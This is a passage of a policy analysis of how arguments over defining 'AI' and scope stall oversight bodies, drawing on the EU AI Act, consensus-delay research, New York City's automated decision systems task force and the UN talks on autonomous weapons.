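# How disputes over definitions and scope consume AI oversight bodies, and which institutional designs prevent it

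## What a boundary decides and why a body can get stuck on it

Governments, legislatures and international organisations have set up many bodies to oversee artificial intelligence. Some examine systems already in use, some write requirements for them, and some advise on what the requirements should be. Each needs to know which systems it covers, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" is little help because people use it for programs as different as a chess engine, a chatbot and a tool that reads eye scans. Some bodies deal with the question in a meeting or two, while others spend most of their time on it and leave much of their other work undone.

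Three kinds of body matter here. An advisory group recommends policy but can't compel anyone to follow it. It usually sits for a fixed term, and its members may include officials, academics, company representatives and campaigners. A standards committee writes technical documents on how to build or test a product. Many of its members work for firms that will have to follow those documents, and the committee normally decides by consensus. A safety institute is a government office whose staff test AI models and study their risks. Its director can settle internal disagreements, but the government decides what the institute may examine.

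A body's mandate consists of the tasks, powers and time that its founders give it. Four terms within the mandate are easily confused. A definition specifies what kind of thing a term covers. Scope is the set of systems, actors or uses that a body may examine or a rule applies to. In the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's examples, "this regulation applies to AI" states a scope, and "AI means..." begins a definition. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) also divides scope by what, whom, where and when a rule regulates. A threshold is a number above which a rule applies, such as an amount of computation used in training. A risk category is a group of uses that the law treats alike because they could cause similar harm.

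A bank that scores loan applicants faces all four kinds of boundary. The definition determines whether its scoring program counts as an AI system. The scope determines whether the law covers the bank, given where it operates and any exemptions. Lending may belong to a high-risk category. If the program runs on a large language model, a threshold may determine the obligations of that model's maker. From here on, "boundary dispute" means a disagreement inside a body about definition or scope, as opposed to what the body should do about the things covered.

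### What the AI Act's definition switches on

In the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, much can depend on one sentence, the definition of an AI system. It is the first of 68 definitions in Article 3, and it describes a "machine-based system" that has some degree of autonomy, may keep adapting after release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

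The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break this sentence into seven elements. Some exclude almost nothing. Every computer program is machine-based, and adaptation is optional, so a program that never changes can still qualify. Whether a program qualifies depends mostly on the word "infers". Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, excludes programs that only execute rules written wholly by people. The Commission counts a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an AI system, along with an old-fashioned expert system that derives a diagnosis from encoded medical knowledge. It does not count ordinary spreadsheet software, a database filter or a dashboard of last month's sales.

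The guidelines get harder to follow near the boundary. They exclude a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature, even where it technically counts as machine learning, because its performance is so basic. The Commission also excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods, and it names logistic regression among those methods. Banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so lawyers have room to argue over whether the Act covers these systems.

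If a program meets the definition, three sets of rules may apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, carry heavier duties, which start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service. Some other systems, including chatbots, must meet transparency requirements. If a program fails the definition, none of these rules apply to it, however much harm it does. Even among systems that meet the definition, the European Commission expects the "vast majority" to face no requirements under the Act. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate chapter, and their duties depend on their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's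 *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable.

Practitioners find it hard to decide whether the Act covers a system. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the Act into a decision tree and studied 78 employees of one large company using it to classify systems, 11 under observation and 67 on their own. The tree begins with geography and exemptions. It then asks whether the system generates outputs from inputs, decides with some autonomy and goes beyond fixed rules, and a "no" puts the system out of scope. The main difficulties included interpreting the legal definitions and the reach of the law, though plain explanations and worked examples helped a good deal.

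The Commission itself treats the question as open. Its guidelines are not binding, the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on interpretation, and the Commission says no exhaustive list of what falls inside or outside the definition is possible. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, had already complained about the February 2025 version in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

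### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the rule should cover.

In this example, all the numbers are invented. A city office has 1,000 software tools, and 40 of them affect people's rights because they help decide who gets housing or benefits, or whom the police visit. A broad definition might cover "any software that processes data to support a decision", and a narrow one "any software that learns from data". The office sorts its tools under each definition, with the following results.

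| Definition | Tools covered | Rights-affecting tools covered | Covered without need | Rights-affecting tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 600 | 40 | 560 | 0 |
| Narrow | 25 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The broad definition covers every tool that matters, but 14 of every 15 reviews go to tools like the room-booking chart. A team that reviews five tools a week would need 120 weeks, which is longer than many advisory groups exist. With the narrow definition, the same team finishes in five weeks but never reviews 25 of the 40 tools that matter. One of those might be a points formula that an official entered ten years ago and that is still used to rank families for housing. New York City's task force on automated decision systems had to deal with the common objection that a broad definition would include every spreadsheet. That objection is valid, but it doesn't account for tools like the points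 formula that a narrow definition would miss.

Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana have raised the same worry about the AI Act. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of public lists of government algorithms, they warn that if the Act's definition of AI excludes rule-based automation, the EU's database and every national register that borrows the definition will omit fixed scoring and eligibility formulas.

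Schuett doubts that any definition of "AI" can escape the trade-off. He derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good drafting practice: a definition should avoid over-inclusion, avoid under-inclusion, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He then checks existing definitions of AI, from those of the field's pioneers to that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many laws copy. He finds them over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, and considers it debatable whether they are understandable and practicable. They clearly meet only the flexibility requirement. He recommends dropping the term and naming the sources of risk instead: how developers build a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. A rule might cover facial recognition for law enforcement based on supervised learning (training on labelled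 examples).

One objection is that courts handle vague words all the time. Schuett answers that "AI" is far vaguer than most words, and that leaving the question to judges changes who must solve it without making it easier. That seems right, but by his own scoring, none of the three kinds of wording in his remedy passes the test for under-inclusion. Joining them with "and" narrows the definition, which excludes harmless tools but can also exclude harmful ones. With a rule for "housing, benefits and policing tools", the invented office would find the 40 quickly, but only because somebody had already decided which fields counted.

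### Five causes of a stall

Some combination of five conditions turns a drafting problem into a stall that can occupy a group of competent people for a year.

A body can get stuck on a definition when every later duty depends on it, because members then judge each draft by its consequences. A vendor wants to know whether its product will need an audit, and an agency wants to know how many staff the paperwork will take. Nobody can answer, because the body has not discussed audits or paperwork yet, so members dispute those duties early by arguing over the definition, each for the wording that would be safest in the worst case.

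The problem gets worse if the body writes its definition before it has seen real cases. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey that asked 98 AI researchers whether each of six technologies relied on AI. For automated licence-plate readers 80% agreed at least somewhat, for the voice assistant Siri 93%, for heat-sensing cameras 11% and for binoculars nobody. Only the Roomba robot vacuum split the group, at 60%. But when 18 of the researchers wrote definitions of AI, the two people who sorted these into four standard types initially agreed on just 56% of them. So experts who have no common definition can still agree about most of the technologies they are shown. The finding applies to an oversight body only in part, because its members are often not AI researchers. Earlier work on city governments by some of the same team found that officials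 did not regard licence-plate readers as AI at all.

Under a strict consensus rule, a text passes only if no member formally objects, so one member can stop the work over any disagreement. Standards bodies use softer wording, but a determined minority can still delay a text for a long time. The International Organization for Standardization asks for the absence of "sustained opposition" from any important interest, and its American counterpart says that consensus need not mean unanimity. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured this kind of delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards that run the internet. Simcoe compared standards with documents that the same committees publish through the same procedure but do not endorse as standards, so that much less is at stake. Between 1993 and 2003, each additional percentage point of private-sector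 participation added 7.8 days to a standard. Participation rose by about 30 points in the 1990s, which works out to roughly eight months. Company participation is a stand-in for vested interest, but the comparison group makes ordinary slowness an unlikely explanation.

In Simcoe's accompanying model, some delay is worth having because proposals improve while people argue. Delay becomes excessive only when members gain privately from having their own version adopted and cannot easily compensate one another. Oversight bodies tend to meet both conditions. A campaigner, for example, can hardly pay a company to accept an audit.

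The fourth condition is that delay costs the objectors nothing, because no rule applies in the meantime. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, show what happens when it does cost them something. They treat a consensus process as a war of attrition in which two sides hold out until one gives in. Call the winner's share of the benefit W and the loser's share L. Vested interest is then

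v = (W − L) / L

and the time for which a side with a proposal of given quality holds out rises in proportion to v. With W = 3 and L = 2, v is 0.5. Raise W to 4 and v becomes 1, so the same side waits twice as long. If W equals L, nobody waits. The waiting also does some good in this model, since the side with the better proposal holds out longer and wins. But Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sides prefer either proposal to having no standard, and that neither earns anything until they agree. A company that would come under a new rule is in a different position. It already has the outcome it likes best.

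Last, the mandate may leave the boundary open. Legislators who cannot agree on what a law should cover can create a body, give it a broad phrase and leave its members to work out what the phrase means. The members then have to settle the political disagreement with less time and less authority than the legislators had. A definition in the founding text helps, but only partly, because a body that inherits a definition also inherits its ambiguities. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found that most regulatory definitions derive from the OECD's. They also carry over its ambiguities, above all the unclear line between a model and the system built around it.

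### A bargaining example

A hypothetical example shows how the veto and free delay work together. Five members have 18 months to agree on a definition. Four are public agencies and civic groups that want a broad one, and the fifth is a company that sells software to the city. The broad definition would cost the company €100,000 a month in audits and paperwork, and the narrow one would cost it €20,000. Attending the meetings costs it €5,000 a month. No rule applies until all five members agree, even if the 18 months run out.

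Under a consensus rule, the company saves €95,000 for each month it objects to the broad definition, or €1.71 million over the whole mandate. The obvious compromise, the narrow definition, does not remove the incentive, because blocking it still saves €15,000 a month, or €270,000 in all. The incentive is stronger over three years. Objecting costs 18 × €5,000 = €90,000 and nothing after that, while agreeing in the first month means 36 months of compliance. The company should therefore sign only if compliance costs less than €90,000 / 36 = €2,500 a month, which in effect means a definition that leaves its product out.

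A company can delay oversight without ever arguing against it. It can ask for one more clarification at each meeting, and each question may be fair.

If three votes out of five are enough instead, the other four members adopt the broad definition in the first month, and the company pays €100,000 a month from then on. Objecting no longer delays the decision, so the company does better to win votes by trading. It might offer access to its records if two other members will back an exemption for small tools.

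Majority voting also has drawbacks. If three of the five members had been software companies, they could have adopted the narrow definition, or an even narrower one, just as quickly. A vote also settles little when the losers can leave, as a state can leave a treaty or a firm can abandon a voluntary standard. The gain from waiting exists because no rule applies in the meantime, so a fallback rule that applied the broad definition until the members agreed would remove that gain while keeping the veto.

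### Cause, symptom or choice

The example assumes a member with a motive. Real members rarely announce theirs, which leaves two rival readings of a body that got stuck.

On one reading, the boundary dispute causes the failure. The members wanted to do the work, but the question was hard and nobody had given them a way to settle it. Krafft and colleagues take this view of the international talks on autonomous weapons, calling the lack of an agreed definition a major barrier to consensus. If they are right, a body that receives a workable definition should start making progress, and people with the same interests should often disagree about where the boundary belongs.

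On the other reading, members who oppose oversight argue about definitions because that is more respectable than arguing against any inspection of their own products. In that case, settling the definition would only move their resistance to cost, evidence or jurisdiction, and a member's position on the wording would depend on what that member stands to lose. Outside any committee, the facial recognition company Clearview AI told regulators that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces, according to Sun and colleagues. The company had an obvious interest in having the two treated separately. However, Sun and colleagues add that differences in privacy law had the most influence on how the dispute ended in each country.

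The research gives some support to both readings, that interests cause these disputes and that confusion does. Simcoe's eight months suggest that interests are the cause, although his committees were choosing among technologies that they all wanted to see standardised. The survey by Krafft and colleagues is consistent with either reading. If experts agree on most concrete cases, a body that starts from cases might avoid the confusion. But if the cases are that clear, long confusion about them needs another explanation. Only detailed evidence about particular bodies can distinguish the two readings, especially evidence of what happened after somebody offered a compromise.

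A third view is that setting the boundary is part of a body's substantive work, not a preliminary to it, because choosing what to look at determines whose problems the body will take up. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* quotes the researcher Nieuwenhuizen, who studied Dutch registers and calls the choice of what to list "inherently a political choice". More than half of the municipalities in that study had listed nothing.

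Two definitions can both be clear and still lead an oversight body to focus on different systems. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 policy documents and found that 57% of the definitions compared machines with human thought or behaviour. Researchers preferred definitions based on tasks and goals: 72% of those who wrote their own did so in these terms, and 65% of a second group chose one of this type from a list. Krafft and colleagues argue that definitions based on human likeness draw attention towards future machines and away from systems already in use, such as licence-plate readers. The contrast has weakened since the survey in 2019, because general-purpose models now do a lot of work that once required people, but the choice of definition can still affect where a body directs its attention.

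Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations without defining anything. A body that only gives advice can evidently do this, but it is much harder for a body whose rules people must obey. That is a reason to expect a standards committee to be more patient than an advisory group with the work of setting boundaries.

### How to tell that a body was consumed

Slowness alone proves little, but three things help show whether a body got stuck on a boundary. The first is the share of its allotted time the body spent on the boundary, which outsiders can often estimate from minutes and drafts. If 12 of 18 months passed before anyone discussed a remedy, the share is two thirds. The second is how many of the tasks in its founding text the body completed, though it may also have left work undone because it lacked money or because agencies refused to hand over information. The third is whether the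 dispute was ever settled and, if so, whether anyone used the result.

Suppose an oversight body spends 12 months arguing over a definition, then closes without agreeing on one or inspecting anything. The dispute has consumed it. Another body might also take 12 months to agree on wording and have to rush its recommendations, but if its successors apply the definition for ten years, the dispute has produced something of lasting use.

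## New York City's task force on automated decision systems

In January 2018 New York became the first US jurisdiction to enact a law creating a task force on government use of algorithms. The task force had 18 months to recommend how the city should manage software that helps its agencies make decisions, such as which school a child attends or where the police patrol. Its members spent much of that time trying to agree on what an "automated decision system" was, and never did. Two long accounts of the process agree on most of the events but disagree about what went wrong. One is the task force's final report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). The other, from critics, is *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" from the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University.

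### From source code to a task force

The law began as a much more demanding bill. On 24 August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, proposed that agencies publish the source code (the human-readable text of a program) of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. The public could then have inspected and tested the code. According to Richardson, Vacca was frustrated that he could not answer constituents' questions about these systems' results.

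At a hearing in October, city officials doubted that the bill was feasible and said that publishing code would make the city's systems less secure and easier to game. The administration also worried about its contracts with vendors, according to *Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (Greyerbiehl, 2020), written for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group.

One compromise draft from that autumn required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in use, with its purpose, and created a task force. By 7 December the bill no longer required the list and only created the task force. The council passed this version 47–0 on 11 December. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law in January as Local Law 49 of 2018.

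The council and the administration disagreed about disclosure, so they removed it from the bill to get the bill passed. They did not settle whether the task force itself could see a list of the city's automated decision systems. Richardson notes that no city official said at the time that listing the systems was beyond the task force's mandate.

### The definition and the spreadsheet objection

Local Law 49 defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms", including those based on machine learning, other data processing or artificial intelligence, "which are used to make or assist in making decisions".

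Members soon noticed how much the definition covered. In the task force's own example, a city employee enters figures in a spreadsheet, adds them with a formula and looks at the total. The formula is an algorithm run by a computer, and the total helps somebody decide something, so on a literal reading the employee has used an automated decision system. An internet search also qualifies, since a search engine ranks pages by algorithm and an official may read one before making a decision. The techniques listed after "including" are only examples, so they exclude nothing, and the definition sets no minimum for how much a system must "assist" a decision. Jeff Thamkittikasem, who chaired the task force and directed the Mayor's Office of Operations, told a public forum that the definition "could even include a pocket calculator", according to Frost (2019), in *Bias and secrecy among pitfalls of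 NYC’s algorithm use, experts say*. The word "decision" was also hard to apply, because an agency's action often follows a sequence of decisions.

The objection is right about that sentence, but other provisions of the law reduced the problem. All six of the task force's assignments concerned an "agency automated decision system", a narrower term for systems that agencies use in decisions about rules, policies or actions "that impact the public". The term covers a spreadsheet for ranking benefit claims but not one for ordering printer paper. The council seems to have expected the definition to cover too much, since the first assignment was to propose criteria for choosing which of these systems the task force's procedures should cover.

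The remaining assignments covered explanations for people affected by a decision, tests for discrimination, remedies for harm, public information, and archiving. The city did not have to follow any of the recommendations. The law set no voting rule, but the task force chose to recommend only what its members could agree on. This gave a determined minority something close to a veto.

### Eighteen months

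De Blasio announced the task force on 16 May 2018. It had 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers with other jobs. The co-chairs all worked for the city. The task force included officials from the police, education, transport and child welfare agencies, as well as computer scientists, civil rights lawyers and the head of a technology industry group.

The members started meeting that summer and took up the definition first. On 17 August a coalition of advocates and researchers sent them an alternative, which the AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019) reprints. The alternative covered any software, system or process that "aims to aid or replace human decision making", and it mentioned decisions "that impact human welfare". A spreadsheet could also meet this definition. To deal with trivial cases, the coalition proposed that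 agencies publish the systems and categories they had left out, such as "short-lived Microsoft Excel formulae", with their reasons, and that the public be able to challenge an exclusion.

Greyerbiehl points out that the outside coalition agreed on its wording within weeks. The comparison with the task force is a little unfair, because most of the coalition's members already wanted stricter oversight and it didn't need the police department's consent. But its letter gave the task force a text to amend, and by Richardson's account the chairs thanked the coalition and never consulted it again.

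Richardson describes the definition as the main subject of deliberation through the autumn and winter. She was an active critic of the process, but the task force's own statement that it had considered other definitions "over many months" largely supports her account. The members also heard briefings on procurement, privacy, the city's administrative courts and human rights enforcement, and they had to teach one another the basics of several fields.

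In March 2019 the coalition complained that the task force had barely engaged the public, and the city comptroller, New York's elected financial watchdog, asked the chairs for information on eight types of system that agencies were using. At an oversight hearing of the council's technology committee on 4 April, the chairs admitted that they had no agreed definition and that the task force had not reviewed any city systems. Thamkittikasem added that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems for the members or the public.

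The share of the mandate that had passed by then is easy to work out. The 18 months from 16 May 2018 to 16 November 2019 contain 549 days, and the hearing took place on day 323:

323 / 549 ≈ 0.59

The task force had used 59% of its time before it looked at any of the subjects it was supposed to make recommendations about. The definition alone took at most that share, because the briefings took up part of the same period.

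On 30 May, 69% of the way through the task force's mandate, the chairs told a public forum that they had published a checklist for deciding whether a tool met the definition in Local Law 49, and members there disagreed about what the checklist contained. By then the task force had begun collecting proposals from the public, experts and its own members, more than 400 in all. It spent the rest of its time looking for proposals that every member could accept. De Blasio released the final report on 19 November 2019.

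### Definition or access

According to the official account, the main difficulty was that members disagreed about how broad the definition should be. Some wanted to keep the broad wording because a narrower one might exclude tools that deserved review. Others thought the broad wording would draw attention away from the tools the law was meant for and make any recommendation impossible to carry out. Several members proposed specific replacements, but none won general support. To make progress, the members turned to their first assignment, the criteria, and from there to priority levels. Their diagram shows automated decision systems as part of the larger set of all computerised systems. Some automated decision systems need no management, and the rest have low, medium or high priority. A dotted line marks the outer boundary of the category because the members were uncertain where it belonged.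 The task force thus kept the broad definition and proposed to rank the systems within it.

Critics say that the city would not tell the task force what systems it had. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* reports that Albert Fox Cahn, who attended some meetings for a civil rights group, wrote of "delays, and obfuscations" followed by outright denials. A city spokesman replied that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and events and had misunderstood the law. But at the April hearing and both public forums, members from outside government also complained about the lack of access.

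One of those members, AI Now Institute co-founder Meredith Whittaker, objected to the suggestion that the broad definition had been an obstacle. In a statement quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, she wrote that she and other outside members had repeatedly argued for a broad definition, under which a tool's purpose and context would determine whether it counted. Spreadsheets could qualify, and MuckRock gives a good reason for including them: an Excel formula that weights the factors in benefit eligibility can change the course of someone's life.

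The task force's later work is the best evidence that the lack of permission to study systems was a bigger obstacle than the lack of a definition. After it had worked out a procedure for legal review, it examined four systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments, even though it still had no agreed definition. Clear examples were also easy to find. A week after the April hearing, the AI Now Institute published a chart of known city systems, compiled from press reports and public documents. Thamkittikasem named the program that matches students to schools as something the term plainly covered. This fits the survey by Krafft and colleagues, in which researchers agreed about most of the technologies they were shown without having a common definition.

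The two obstacles were related. According to the task force, some members opposed reviewing examples partly because it was hard to identify tools that met such a broad definition. But reviewing examples was probably the quickest way to work out which tools the definition should cover.

The city had decent reasons for not producing a full list of its automated decision systems in 2018. A complete inventory, unlike a handful of examples, needs a rule about what to include, and an agency that applied Local Law 49 literally would have had to list its spreadsheets. Agencies also had a duty to protect personal data and vendors' trade secrets. But these reasons don't explain why task force members had to wait for most of the mandate to see four systems.

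People's positions on the wording also seem to have corresponded to where they worked, at least if Whittaker is right that the outside members argued for a broad definition while the chairs treated breadth as a problem. The official report does not identify who held which view, so this pattern rests on her account and a few public remarks. It would be consistent with the dispute over scope reflecting a deeper disagreement. Members were also divided over whether a new city office should have enforcement powers and how much technical detail agencies should have to report. An agreed definition would have resolved neither question. The administration also had little to lose by waiting, since agencies could keep using their systems.

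On balance, limited access constrained the task force more than the argument over the definition did, and the access problem stemmed from a dispute about disclosure that the council had left unresolved in 2017. The argument over the definition still set the task force back. By the time members moved on to priority levels, they had little more than six months left, and they concluded that they would need more time to develop the framework properly.

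### What the report delivered

In an appendix, the task force matched each of the six assignments to at least two recommendations. In most of these recommendations, it left the work to a proposed central office that would write the guidelines, which it called an "Organizational Structure".

| Assignment in Local Law 49 | What the task force recommended | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing which systems the procedures cover | Thirteen characteristics to consider, such as the use of personal information and the effect on liberty or finances | How to weight them, and which systems come first |
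| A way for people to get an explanation of a decision | Adding information about algorithms to agencies' existing channels for inquiries, plus a single online portal | What an explanation must contain, and how soon it must arrive |
| A procedure for detecting disproportionate impact on protected groups | Assessments that compare outcomes and errors between groups | How large a difference is too large |
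| A procedure for dealing with harm | A prompt meeting of officials to draw up a plan of action | Compensation, and when an agency must stop using a system |
| Public information about each system | Agency reports on the highest-priority tools, which the city would publish where the law allows | A list of the systems, and which details are compulsory |
| The feasibility of archiving systems and their data | Good practice on keeping data, and archiving of older published reports | Whether archiving the systems themselves is feasible |

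The task force listed archiving as unresolved and partly answered its other five assignments. Local Law 49 called for recommendations on the "development and implementation" of procedures, so the task force arguably complied by advising the city to set up an office to develop them. But it gave the council no procedure it could enact.

The coalition's letter of August 2018 had made more specific proposals. It suggested that agencies answer requests for an explanation within 20 days, or within five business days when something like benefits was at stake. It also offered a numerical test for unequal impact and asked the council to give injured people a right to sue. Some of these ideas may have been unworkable or too expensive. Members who resisted detail warned that it would suggest more certainty than the task force had, which was a sensible worry given that they had seen only four systems.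 Because recommendations required agreement, members also sometimes settled on a general one when a more precise one would have lost support.

Laura Feyer, a spokesperson for the city, told MuckRock that the report reflected "an overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations", although not everyone had agreed on every issue.

### Reporting under a different definition

De Blasio acted on the main recommendation the same day by issuing Executive Order 50, which created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer within the Mayor's Office of Operations. In February 2020 Greyerbiehl found that the post had no budget yet and that its power to obtain information from agencies was unclear. The city cut the post in 2022, under Mayor Eric Adams, and gave its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*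 (2025).

About four years after dropping the list of systems from Vacca's bill, the council made a form of it compulsory. On 26 November 2019, a week after the report came out, Peter Koo, Vacca's successor as chair of the technology committee, introduced a bill that required annual reporting on the systems agencies use. It became Local Law 35, which the city dates to 2021 and Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) dates to 2022.

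Reporting therefore began without anyone having settled the question that had occupied the task force. The council did not need the agreement of 20 people and could choose a new definition by vote. The new term is "algorithmic tool", and the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) divides its definition into three tests, all of which a tool must meet:

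- It uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method of analysing data.
- It makes or helps to make decisions about policies and how to implement them.
- Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

A sum in a spreadsheet fails the first test, which resolves the objection that troubled the task force. But a hand-written formula for benefit eligibility would probably fail it too, and Whittaker had wanted to keep such tools under consideration.

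The inventories have grown every year:

| Year covered | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

It is hard to tell how complete these numbers are. For 2025, 39 of the 58 participating agencies reported no tools, including the Department of Probation and the Housing Authority. The health department reported 17 and the police three. Agencies first apply the tests to their own software, so an agency that reports none may have no such tools or may read the tests narrowly. Part of the growth may come from better reporting. The city comptroller's office, for example, first took part in 2025 and added two tools.

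Still, the entries contain the kind of information the task force lacked. The child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, describes a model that estimates which children under investigation are most likely to suffer severe harm. Reviewers have time to check about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and the model helps choose which ones. The agency first used it in May 2018, the month in which de Blasio convened the task force. One of the agency's deputy commissioners served on the task force throughout, but the model was not among the four systems it examined.

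The New York City Council has also reused the definition. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, and the automated hiring tools that the city regulates separately, affect employees. The law takes its definition of "algorithmic tool" from the city's administrative code.

Progress beyond listing has been slower. In 2023 the Adams administration published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. The technology office later said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but City & State could not establish how many it had completed. In August 2026 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that the city had only partially implemented 2023 recommendations on AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

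On 25 November 2025 the council tried again with a package of three bills called the GUARD Act. The main bill, Introduction 199, passed 48–0. It would create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess tools before agencies deploy them, receive complaints from the public and take corrective action. A companion bill would require the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed, according to the New York City Council (2025), and the office would also take over the reporting under Local Law 35. It is unclear whether Introduction 199 has become law. *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), a page on the legislation tracker intro.nyc, lists it as awaiting the mayor's signature and records no step after the council's vote, but a bill becomes law if the mayor takes no action for 30 days.

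The proposed office closely resembles the permanent body the coalition asked for in August 2018, and it has raised familiar doubts. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project complained that the bills set no standards for use or criteria for audits. John Paul Farmer, the city's chief technology officer under de Blasio, wondered whether City Hall would give the office real power. None of the objections City & State reported concerned the definition.

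## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

New York's task force never agreed on what it was supposed to oversee. Governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva settled a similar question about autonomous weapons, but it took them 12 years. An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that can find and attack a target without a person making that choice at the time. The governments agreed on a fuller description on 4 September 2026, but eleven weeks later they could not agree to negotiate binding rules for the weapons it describes. The talks therefore show what can happen after a body settles a dispute over its scope.

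### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that may injure soldiers excessively or strike civilians indiscriminately. Most of its rules are in five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and supporters of new rules want a sixth on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

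The parties held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts at their 2016 review conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite the name, the group's members are national delegations of diplomats, lawyers and military officers. Campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can attend and comment but have no veto. The group can only advise the parties, who decide whether to open treaty negotiations. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years.

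In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. In 2023 it added that states must not deploy autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war. Neither text defined which weapons it covered.

### Broad and narrow proposals

The dispute over how to define autonomous weapons is older than the expert group. In 2012 the US Department of Defense adopted what became the most common definition, according to *So just what is a killer robot*, a paper on the website of the US Air Force's Air University. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Conn, 2016, *Problem defining autonomous weapons*). The department expressly included weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

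Other governments defined autonomy much more narrowly. British military doctrine from 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's broader intent and work out their own way of achieving it. In April 2018 China gave the expert group a paper that listed five characteristics of an autonomous weapon. The weapon had to be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations.

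On a plain reading, the three texts would sort some familiar and some imaginary weapons as follows.

| Weapon | United States, 2012 | United Kingdom, 2011 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it | Covered | Left out | Left out |
| A drone that circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the transmitter, unless its crew recalls it | Covered | Left out | Left out |
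| A drone whose pilot chooses every target | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| A machine that plans its own attacks from a general order, with a person able to halt it | Covered | Covered | Left out |

Armed forces have used weapons like those in the first two rows for decades, so under the broad definition some states would have been negotiating about equipment they already owned. The Chinese description excludes all four. A new treaty based on it would also add little, because existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. In 2018 China announced that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, which under its own description would have restricted it very little.

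A state's position on new rules did not always predict how broadly it defined autonomous weapons. The United States opposed a treaty but had one of the broadest definitions, which it used in an internal policy requiring senior officials to review certain new weapons before approving them. Weapons covered by the definition faced extra scrutiny, which a military can accept far more easily than a ban.

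### Whether the definition had to come first

Delegations also disagreed about the order of work. Some thought it pointless to discuss rules for a class of weapons that nobody could describe. *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems*, a project outline from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proposed first giving delegates a "reality check" on how autonomy works, what existing weapons could already do, and which technical and political factors were helping or limiting development. The resulting report, *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), has a section on the search for a definition and lists existing definitions.

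A group that waits until it fully understands autonomy before writing a description may wait forever, because the technology keeps changing. The argument for waiting is still reasonable, since a description written without understanding the technology would probably be wrong.

The opposite view is that states can settle the definition while they negotiate, because the right wording depends on what the rules will do. A treaty that banned everything it covered would need a narrow definition, while one that required testing and training could have a broad one. States negotiated the ban on cluster munitions this way. In February 2007 a group of states meeting in Oslo committed to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and they agreed on exactly which munitions those were only at the end of the negotiations, in May 2008. But the United States, Russia and China stayed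 out of that process, and the convention's supporters have wanted all three to take part.

Many delegations came to favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. This eased the problem of order a little, because a broad definition is less threatening when a state can accept that a weapon falls within it without agreeing to give the weapon up.

### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

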